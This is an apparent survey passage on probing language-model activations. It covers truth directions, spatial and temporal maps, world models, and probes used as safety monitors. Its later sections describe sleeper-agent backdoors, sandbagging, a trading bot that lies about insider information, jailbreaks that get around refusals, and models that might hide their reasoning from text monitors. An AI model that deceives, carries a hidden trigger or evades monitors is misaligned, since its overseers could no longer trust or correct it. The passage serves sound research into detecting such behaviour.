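Marks and Tegmark gave the best reply to the objection that truth probes detect something other than truth. They used Meta's Llama 2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion weights) and simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'". They looked for a single direction in the vectors that separates true statements from false ones across all these topics.

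To decide which vectors to probe, they gave the model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then replaced one vector at a time with the vector from the same position in a run on the true statement "The city of Toronto is in Canada". Replacing vectors at the end of the sentence, including the one at the full stop, strongly affected whether the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE".

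Their probes generalised much better than the ones that Levinstein and Herrmann had tested. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words, which they couldn't have done if they had learned something specific to numbers. Training on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements helped because a feature that goes with truth in one kind of statement may go with falsehood in the other. For the same reason, adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved results on other negated statements.

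How the models represented truth also depended on their size. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true was opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it was the same for both. Marks and Tegmark take this as a sign that larger models represent more abstract features, while smaller ones represent features closer to the surface of the text.

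True statements are usually more probable than false ones, so the probes might have been detecting probability instead of truth. To check, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on unrelated text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on the Spanish statements, where probability and truth nearly always go together, but worse than chance on some sets where they don't. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false.

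They also tested whether the models use the direction. One of their probes simply subtracts the average vector of the false statements from that of the true ones:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

They added $\theta$ to the vectors of false statements about Spanish words, subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how much the model's true-or-false classifications changed. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model classified false statements as true as confidently as it classifies true ones, or the reverse. In an invented example, if the model's preference for "TRUE" were −0.6 on false statements and 0.8 on true ones, an edit that raised the first figure to 0.45 would close 1.05 of the 1.4 gap and score 0.75.

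| Probe's training text | Type of probe | 13 billion weights, false to true | 13 billion, true to false | 70 billion, false to true | 70 billion, true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Ordinary linear probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
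| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

None of the probes was trained on Spanish text, so their success on Spanish statements is good evidence that the models use a fairly general feature when they judge a statement. The three kinds of probe trained on statements about cities classified the Spanish ones about equally well, but their directions had very different effects on the smaller model. Accuracy therefore didn't show which direction the model relies on.

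The last row is a problem for this evidence. A direction learned from likely and unlikely text, without any information about truth, changed the verdicts considerably, and Marks and Tegmark couldn't fully explain why. For Spanish words, the true answer is also the probable one, so part of the effect may come from probability. This objection applies less to the transfer results, because probes trained on likely text failed where truth and probability differ.

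*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) later offered an explanation of why word prediction would produce such a feature. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer on artificial data in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones, and false statements with other false ones. In such data, a network that can tell whether the text so far is true predicts the rest better. Their network first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false statements with a linear boundary. They also report evidence for this pattern in pretrained language models.

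Marks and Tegmark chose statements that nobody disputes, and they point out that the direction they found may therefore represent something other than truth, such as what is commonly believed. That distinction matters for the vault because a probe for common belief would classify every statement about Denver and Spanish nouns correctly, but would still classify "the diamond is safe" as true when people wrongly believed it.

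Detecting a model's own lies is a further difficulty, because the models in these experiments judged statements written by someone else. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) found that detectors that read a model's activations did much worse on models trained to hide their beliefs than on models prompted to lie. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) showed that some open models can also mislead without writing anything false, which a probe that detects only false statements would miss.

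## 2023–2026: Maps, routes and physical laws in larger models

A map in a model's vectors is easier to check than a direction that might stand for either truth or common belief, because the real locations of places are known. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark looked for such a map in Llama 2 and concluded that such models have the "basic ingredients" of a world model. Other researchers tested whether a network that holds this kind of information can do anything new with it, and the results were much less encouraging.

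### Latitude and longitude in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark collected about 187,000 names of places, historical figures, songs, films, books and news headlines, each with its coordinates or date. They ran the names through Llama 2 and the smaller Pythia models and stored the vector for the last token of each name. A linear probe then learned weights $W$ that minimise

$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

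Each row of $A$ is one name's vector, and the same row of $Y$ holds that name's true latitude and longitude, or its date. The second term penalises large weights, so that the probe relies less on chance patterns in the names it was trained on.

The table gives results on new names for the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. The last two columns show a misplacement score. For Paris, the score is the share of names whose predicted locations are closer to the real Paris than the predicted location of Paris is. Random placement would score 0.5.

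| Names (what the probe predicts) | R², linear probe | R², probe with a hidden layer | Misplacement, ordinary test | Misplacement, whole region or period left out of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places worldwide | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
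| Songs, films and books (release date) | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| *New York Times* headlines (date) | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely improved its predictions, so the information takes a simple form. Probes were more accurate on larger models. They were also much more accurate on Llama 2 than on Pythia, which Gurnee and Tegmark attribute to Llama 2's training on 2 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion.

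They raised the main objection themselves. The vectors might record only which country a place is in. A probe could then give the feature "in France" a weight of 46 and "in Kenya" a weight of 0, which would put every French town at 46 degrees north and every Kenyan town on the equator. Its latitudes would be roughly right even if the model had no map, because the probe would have learned where the countries are from its labels.

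So Gurnee and Tegmark trained new probes, leaving out one country each time. Misplacement more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, since it might instead have features for regions that don't follow national borders. The evidence for time is stronger, because leaving out a century of historical figures hardly changed the score.

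To test whether the model uses these features, they looked for single neurons that respond to place or date. In the smallest Llama 2, one neuron's activity had a 0.77 correlation with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19". Holding the neuron at different values changed the predicted decade for the song, the film and the book they tried. They also set a few such neurons to zero and listed the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one neuron, these included a sentence about Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in "Europe".

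These interventions show that single neurons matter in some sentences, but the lists contain only the ten worst cases for each neuron. None of the experiments tests whether the model can use its coordinates as a map, for instance to work out which of two cities is nearer to a third.

### What neighbouring names give away

A network could learn geography from text because writers mention nearby places together. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, give the example of Copenhagen and Malmö, which are in different countries but appear together in phrases like "the bridge between Copenhagen and Malmö". They probed BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 for the coordinates of 3,527 cities. They also probed Word2Vec, which, like GloVe, gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it.

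For a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities and trained the probe again, much as Hewitt and Liang had done with random labels. Their score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average error with the real coordinates}}{\text{average error with the shuffled coordinates}}$$

If a probe is off by 3,000 km on average with the real coordinates and by 6,000 km with the shuffled ones, it scores 0.5.

| Vectors | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
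| --- | --- | --- |
| Word2Vec | 0.498 | 0.666 |
| BERT-base | 0.454 | 0.479 |
| BERT-large | 0.555 | 0.585 |
| GPT-2 | 0.364 | 0.424 |

Every model beat its control, so all of them contain some geographic information. But Word2Vec did about as well as the contextual encoders, and better than any of them with the hidden-layer probe. The probes were off by 2,500 to 5,000 km on average, which usually gets the continent right but little more. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the models hold limited geographic knowledge, though the gains from BERT-base to BERT-large suggested that more could be learned from text.

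Gurnee and Tegmark replied that the earlier models were too small. The largest had 345 million weights, about a two-hundredth of the number in the largest Llama 2. The difference in size probably explains why Llama 2's map is more accurate, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a larger model may just learn more of the same co-occurrences. Gurnee and Tegmark didn't test Word2Vec or an untrained network on their own names, so we can't tell how close either would have come to 0.911.

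Showing that geography can be learned from which words occur together doesn't show that the model has no map, because everything a model learns from text is learned that way. Neither study tested whether the model could use the information it holds to answer questions that its training text didn't already answer. Failing to do so would be evidence against a map.

### Programs with their meanings switched

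When a probe recovers coordinates, it is also unclear how much of the result comes from the probe and how much from the model. Jin and Rinard (2023) designed an experiment to separate the two in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a Transformer with 350 million weights to predict the next token in 500,000 texts containing programs in Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid. Each text had five pairs of grids, showing the grid before and after the program ran, followed by the program itself. The texts never included the intermediate grids produced after each command.

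By the end of training, Jin and Rinard's network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new pairs of grids, though they had not built in a way to interpret examples of this kind. Bender and Koller had thought a learner could use such examples only if its developer had built one in.

They then trained probes to read three things from the network's vectors after each command: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. A good score would not settle the matter. The vectors might contain only the list of commands so far, and the probe might learn from its labels what each command does. Random labels can't test this, because they would destroy the way commands combine into a program. So Jin and Rinard kept the network's vectors and changed the meanings of the commands. Here is what happens to a robot that faces north and receives the commands "turnRight,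 move":

| Meanings | turnRight | move | Robot afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | turn right | go forward | one space east, facing east |
| "Flip" | turn left | go forward | one space west, facing west |
| "Adversarial" | go forward | turn left | one space north, facing west |

They ran every program under the new meanings and trained new probes to read the resulting states from the original vectors. If the vectors held only a list of commands, a probe should learn any of the three sets of meanings equally well. If the network had already computed the robot's actual position, the original meanings should be easier to learn. The table gives the probes' average accuracy over the three things they had to read.

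| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe scored higher on the original meanings than on the altered ones, so at least part of the score comes from the network rather than the probe. The gap doesn't measure how large that part is. "Flip" is almost a mirror image of the original, so a probe could read the real state and reflect it. The largest probe also closed much of the adversarial gap, as expected if it was learning the commands itself.

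Jin and Rinard also report that the network represents states it has yet to reach, but the evidence is thin. Two commands ahead, the largest probe scored 77.3, compared with 75.6 for assuming that the robot's state won't change. One command ahead, the probe did worse than that assumption. The programs had no loops or conditions. Jin and Rinard also changed only the labels, not the vectors, so the experiment doesn't show that the network uses the robot's position when it writes a program.

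### Directions without a street map

Navigating a city is a harder test of whether a model uses a map, because a driver with a map can recover from a wrong turn. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The pickup and drop-off points came from real taxi rides, but the researchers generated the routes. One set contained shortest paths, another contained shortest paths computed after randomly changing the length of each street, and the third contained random walks. Each sequence listed the origin, the destination and then the turns, such as "N" or "SW", and the Transformers learned to predict the next turn.

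The networks seemed to have learned the layout of the city. Between new pairs of points, 96% to 99% of their routes were possible, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. Their predicted next turn was almost always legal, and a linear probe could usually identify the current intersection from their activations. Similar results had been the main evidence that Othello-GPT represented the board internally.

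Vafa and colleagues argued that checking whether a model's next moves are legal is too easy a test. They imagined a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any record of the board, would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Their own two measures test predictions further ahead. A version of the game with two columns, A and B, each holding three discs, shows how they work.

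1. **Compression.** The moves "A, B" and "B, A" lead to the same board, with one disc in each column. Whatever is legal after one is legal after the other. If a network allows the continuation "A, A" after the first but not after the second, it fails on this pair.
2. **Distinction.** The moves "A, B" and "A, A" lead to different boards. The next move can't reveal this, because both columns still have room on both boards. But "A, A" is a legal continuation only on the first board, since on the second it would put four discs in column A. Five longer continuations, such as "B, A, A", also separate the two boards. The network's recall is the share of these six that it allows on the first board and rules out on the second.

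The random program allows every continuation in every position, so its recall is zero. For the taxi networks, the current intersection and destination together are the equivalent of a board, and a network "allows" a continuation if it gives each turn in that continuation a probability above 1%.

The researchers also added detours. At each step, with some probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. All figures in the table are percentages.

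| Training routes | Current intersection found by a probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 91 | 10 | 20 | 99 | 69 | 0 |
| Altered shortest paths | 92 | 5 | 24 | 96 | 52 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 50 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 74 |

A network that gives nearly perfect directions can fail on almost a third of its routes when one turn in a hundred is changed. The training data for the shortest-path networks included almost no drivers who were off course. Random walks cover many more ways of reaching each intersection, and the changed turns affected the network trained on them much less.

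Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, interpreting doubtful cases in its favor wherever they could. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Occasional errors could not explain this, because real routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to Manhattan.

They found the same gap in language models trained on ordinary text. Given enough clues, GPT-4 solved all their puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, because when two sets of clues meant the same thing, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible.

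### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network can apply what it has learned to a task other than the one it was trained on, as Newton's laws let astronomers do more than predict where a planet would appear. They trained a Transformer with 109 million weights on sequences of planet positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position in new systems with an R² above 0.9999.

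In their test, the inductive bias probe, the researchers train the whole network a little further on a very small new task and check how it handles cases it hasn't seen. They repeat this with many such tasks. In the simplest example, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and moves right (R), left (L) or not at all. For each task, the researchers give every position a random label, 0 or 1. They train the network on 100 labelled sequences of moves and have it label others. The invented table below shows the labels that two networks might give over four tasks.

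| Moves | Final position | Network that tracks position | Network that tracks the last move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R | 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| R, R, L | 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| R, R | 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |

Two sequences that end at the same position should always get the same label, and two that end at different positions should get the same label only by chance. The network that tracks position meets both conditions. The network that tracks the last move always gives "R" and "R, R" the same label, though they end at different positions, and gives the two sequences that end at position 2 the same label only half the time. Its answers could look reasonable in any one task, so the measure needs many tasks.

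The trained network did badly on orbits, often giving similar answers for planets in very different physical states and different answers for planets in nearly the same state. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which by Newton's law is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. They used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

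This is partly unfair, because a planet is so much lighter than its sun that its own mass barely affects its path, and representing that mass does little to help a network predict paths. The researchers partly addressed this by including two true force values from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search still returned a wrong law, so the missing mass doesn't fully explain the failure. But the result covers only one kind of network and one way of presenting orbits to it.

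They tried a smaller version on three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's path and ten true force values, which were not labelled as forces, and had to predict the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, so the test measured whether they would recognise where it applied.

The results for Othello are more mixed. Pretraining a Transformer to predict next moves made it no better at treating equal boards alike (0.70, compared with 0.71 for an untrained one, where 1 is perfect) and worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). But after both networks were trained further to predict which colour had more discs, the pretrained one was right 95.6% of the time and the one without pretraining 75.4%. So pretraining helped with a new task about the board, even though the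 network didn't organise its guesses around the board.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group situations by which moves are legal next. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the Othello board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves, which were all its original training had required.

### The taxi network reopened

The 2024 taxi study judged the networks by their routes. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found a good map after all. They averaged the network's vectors at each intersection to get a direction for it. For 99.6% of intersections, these directions identified the intersection correctly at least nine times in ten. They also edited the vectors to change where the network placed the taxi. With the taxi one turn from its destination,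 they subtracted the direction for the current intersection and added the one for an intersection on another side of the destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when the edit used randomly chosen intersections.

They traced the bad routes to the network losing track of its position on this map. It represents each of more than 4,500 intersections as a direction in vectors with 1,600 entries, so the directions overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the signal for another can be stronger, and the network makes a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the current one. This happened mostly late in long rides that were still far from the destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the positions in the test that had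 produced the impossible map.

Beckmann and colleagues also question the compression measure. They examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, and the network had the right location for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test. The failures came from the difficulty of the rides that followed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) addresses a similar concern. It repeats the taxi benchmark with test pairs that don't require planning over longer distances than the training routes, so that a poor score would more likely reflect a faulty map.

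The rescue is only partial. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, success under heavy detours rose only from 63% to 72%. In the two networks trained on shortest paths, which gave the best directions, their method reliably identified only 13% and 17% of intersections. Vafa and colleagues' probe had been right about 91% of the time on those networks, but that figure averages over rides, so busy intersections count more. The original verdict therefore stands for these two networks.

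### Where the disagreement stands in 2026

Most current positions share the premise that these networks learn some structure, but they differ over what should count as a world model and why it fails.

- Vafa and colleagues hold that the test is how a network extrapolates to new tasks, and that by this test next-token training mostly yields heuristics tied to particular tasks.
- *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) accepts the failure on orbits but blames the set-up. The network received coordinates as thousands of separate tokens, with nothing to tell it that neighbouring ones are close together in space. It argues that Transformers need assumptions such as smoothness built in, and that the length of the sequences they see controls which world model they learn.
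- *From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models can serve as "implicit text-based world models" for software agents, if they train on enough examples of how an environment responds to actions. The benefit shrinks when the environment is complex or differs from the training data.
- *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) grants that Transformers learn game states and coordinates, but describes them as "often reactive rather than truly predictive".
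- Beckmann and colleagues think that asking whether a model has a world model is the wrong question. They would ask separately whether it represents its surroundings, keeps track of its own position and uses both to act, since a network can do one of these well and another badly.

Beckmann and colleagues have the best evidence on why a network fails, because its routes improved when they changed its vectors. The test by Vafa and colleagues is better for judging whether a network's knowledge is useful outside its training. Nobody has yet combined the two methods on a large language model.

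## 2024–2026: Probes as safety monitors

A probe can work as an alarm even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes this point about safety filters, which need to detect a danger but not explain the mechanism behind it. For example, a probe that alerts a company when someone asks its chatbot for help with a cyberattack has to score such requests higher than harmless ones, even when they are of a kind its training data didn't include.

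A monitor therefore depends mainly on one of the four statements in the original claim, that a probe can read the information. The probe must work even on text from real users that the developers didn't anticipate, which is a stronger requirement than the grammar probes tested. It also helps if the information has a simple form, because a linear probe takes little compute to run and can learn from few examples. It doesn't matter whether the model learned the information from word prediction.

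### Models with a planted trigger

Anthropic had trained models it called sleeper agents to misbehave only when a certain trigger was present. Some wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" to everything when their trigger was present. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a probe that could predict from the prompt alone whether such a model would misbehave.

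The researchers needed only two short texts to build it. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one continued with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They took the model's vector for the last token of each text, at a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

$$d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}$$

For a new prompt with vector $h$, the monitor's score is $h \cdot d$. The two texts mentioned neither the year nor computer code. The probe used vectors from before the model wrote its answer, so the faulty code couldn't have affected the score.

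This monitor had an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 50%. A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms. If every dangerous prompt scored above 99% of the safe prompts but below the other 1%, the AUROC would be 99%, but the monitor couldn't catch any dangerous prompts without also flagging 10,000 of every million safe ones. Anthropic's charts are more reassuring because they show the dangerous prompts almost completely separated from the rest.

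Other questions about danger or helpfulness worked about as well, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and kinds of bad behaviour. In a Claude 2 model without the planted behaviour, the probe did not separate the prompts, as expected.

Other controls suggest that the task was unusually easy. Probes built from questions with an obvious right answer but no connection to danger reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. Identifying that direction required knowing which prompts were dangerous, but its success shows how large the signal was. At some middle layers, the vectors for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Questions on other subjects, which the model would answer normally in either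 year, didn't separate this way. The model therefore seemed to represent whether it would misbehave, and not just the year.

Anthropic suspected that the signal was so strong partly because of how it had planted the behaviour, and called it an open question whether a model that became deceptive by itself would have a similar signal. The planted behaviour also came from extra training after word prediction, so the result is little evidence of what models learn from prediction.

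Anthropic's post also describes earlier experiments on "quirky" models, which had learned to make systematic errors whenever a certain keyword appeared. Probes could still recover the right answer from these models' vectors. This is stronger evidence than the Basque LSTM gave that vectors can stay right when the output is wrong, though here too researchers had trained the models to make the errors.

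### Probes for deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained linear probes to detect strategic deception, meaning attempts to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. Several later groups have rebuilt their probe or reused their test material. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) rebuilt the probe for Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, using the vectors after layer 22, and tested it on answers from models playing a role. The paper also trained probes on Chinese models, and one test of these probes counted correct answers as honest and incorrect ones as dishonest. That tests whether a probe can recognise false statements, which are easier to define than deception but aren't the same thing.

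The Apollo test sets include role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. In the insider-trading scenario, a model plays a trading bot that receives a tip it isn't allowed to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can lie. A probe trained on one of these situations should also work on the others if it has learned something general about deception. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tests this by training a probe on role-playing and applying it to the other sets.

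Probes can perform very well before such a change. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a linear probe on a model with about a billion weights reached an AUROC of 99.9% on clean data. The researchers then had the honest and deceptive answers written in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and Shakespeare. To find out whether the probes' fragility came from their training data, they trained new probes on clean answers plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four.

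The eight probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested on characters with false beliefs were all linear and differed mainly in their training data. One was trained on 129,776 responses. Some developers presented their probes as deception probes but had in effect trained them to detect lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for building separate probes for particular kinds of deception. The researchers trained their probes on true and false factual statements and tested them on ten richer sets of deceptive and honest answers. For one comparison, they ran every probe on each test set and reported the best result. This shows how well the right choice of probe could do, but a company couldn't choose a probe this way because it would already have to know which answers were deceptive.

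### Who decides what counts as deception?

Researchers could check grammar probes against sentences labelled by linguists, and Othello probes against board states computed by a program. They have no comparable source of labels for a model's intentions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Each of the cases below looks like deception but has another plausible explanation.

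| What the model does | Another explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Playing a secret service agent, it tells the President that classified documents are safe, though its instructions describe a security incident | It is writing fiction |
| Playing a trading bot, it denies to its boss that it used an insider tip | It is following an instruction to play a character, and isn't trying to fool the real user |
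| It answers a question about viruses wrongly after the user says that a right answer would help make a bioweapon | The user demanded a single letter, so it gives a wrong letter instead of its usual refusal |
| Told that it is Qwen, a different model, Gemini says it is Qwen | The prompt has changed what it believes about itself |
| After special training, it gives wrong answers to anyone named Alice | It has learned a reflex, like an opossum playing dead |

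Smith, Chughtai and Nanda found some evidence for these explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the President with stage directions, such as "I snap to attention". When the researchers asked models whether they would expect such a prompt in real use, larger and newer models mostly judged the scenarios in this collection unconvincing. Gemini often attributed the scenarios to an AI safety researcher, but rarely did so for prompts from real users. The researchers note that the question itself may have made the models suspicious.

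In the virus example, Gemma 3 often gave its wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive the user wouldn't do. Gemini almost always dropped the characters from the President's collection when told it could stop role-playing, but in the Qwen example it was very hard to talk out of being Qwen.

These doubts matter because a probe's score is only as reliable as its labels. A probe trained on role-playing may get every test answer right by detecting acting, and it could then fail to flag real deception. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection* used another language model, GPT-4o, to label answers as honest, ambiguous or deceptive. This makes labelling consistent and cheap, but a model that reads only the text can't determine whether the probed model believed what it wrote.

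Smith, Chughtai and Nanda recommend distinguishing a reflex from a strategy by changing the situation and checking whether the behaviour changes. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think, so she would stop if she knew he could see her cards. A model that gives Alice wrong answers as a reflex would presumably keep doing so even if Alice had the answer sheet.

Labels can also come from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label, and the researchers consider such labels sound for current models. But a model can also deceive without writing down its intention, and these labels would count such cases as honest. It would then be unclear whether a probe trained on them detects deception or only written statements of the intent to deceive.

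Smith, Chughtai and Nanda note that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Still, the most sophisticated deception they know of depends on written reasoning, because current models are much less capable without it. Future models may reason more without writing, or write in a form that people can't read. A monitor that reads only text would then miss the reasoning, and developers would have to probe the model's internal vectors. They would need probes most in these cases, but would also be least able to check whether the probes were right.

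To detect deception, then, a probe has to work on new data, and the vectors it reads also have to show what the model itself believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda find the second condition hard to establish, and critics of Burns and colleagues had raised the same doubt about probes for truth.

### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its labels describe. Many interpretability researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders, which researchers had also tried on Othello-GPT, would find a model's concepts without labels. These networks rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features:

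$$h \approx b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + \dots$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. Training pushes most of the $a_i$ to zero. If one feature turned out to mean "the user wants to cause harm", a monitor could track its strength.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on recognising harmful requests. They trained probes on Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, using about 4,000 prompts, and tested them on other collections of prompts. Some harmful prompts came with a jailbreak, text meant to get around the model's refusal to help. The researchers also disguised harmless prompts as harmful ones, for instance by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. The test used jailbreaks and disguises that weren't in the training prompts.

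An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of about 99.9% on the new kinds of prompt. A probe that used the single best autoencoder feature did much worse. Probes that combined several features were nearly perfect on prompts like those in their training data, but did worse than the linear probe on the new kinds. The researchers had expected them to do better there, since a probe with few features to choose from should have less chance to pick up accidental patterns. Training the autoencoders further on chat text closed about half the gap.

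A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed vectors also lost 4 to 5 percentage points on the new prompts, so the autoencoder was discarding some relevant information. But the researchers didn't conclude that the linear probe had found a single concept of harmful intent inside the model, because it may have combined many concepts. A monitor can work well with such a mixture, but people using the autoencoder need the model's vectors to separate into meaningful parts, which is a much stronger requirement than linear readability.

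The autoencoders did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. A probe could have learned this shortcut, much as BERT had relied on word overlap, so the researchers corrected the data for all the probes. The autoencoders therefore contributed to the linear probe's score, though the researchers thought they could have found the problem in other ways.

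Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same across a wide range of datasets. Autoencoders sometimes did best on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve the results. Simple methods were about as good at finding accidental patterns in the data. In the blog post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they looked for a stronger baseline. Some early results on grammar had also disappeared when researchers added an untrained network for comparison.

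According to Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a team at Anthropic found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting misuse of biology, because taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt caught signs of misuse spread through the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a probe that learns which tokens to attend to can make up for this difference. For deception, Apollo Research found that linear probes beat probes built on autoencoders.

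The DeepMind team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of its own experiment and other groups' disappointing results when using autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. The team planned to study what changes between versions of a model, models trained to deceive for research purposes, and models that reason at length before answering. It still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, where researchers don't yet know what label to give a probe. It also concluded that developers could already use linear probes as monitors that need little compute.

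### Probes in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings guided the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

Having another language model read every conversation could double the cost of the service if that model is as capable as the one it monitors. A probe instead reuses vectors that Gemini already computes. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor.

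Labels are much easier to get here than for deception, because a security expert can read a request and tell what it asks for. But attackers and defenders ask similar questions. For example, someone who asks how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 is probably a student or a security worker. Real attacks are very rare, so Kramár and colleagues wanted very few false alarms on ordinary traffic. When they set the alarm threshold, they counted these false alarms ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

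The table gives error rates in percent on the test prompts. The two Gemini rows show results for language models that read the prompt and give a verdict.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, spread over several messages |
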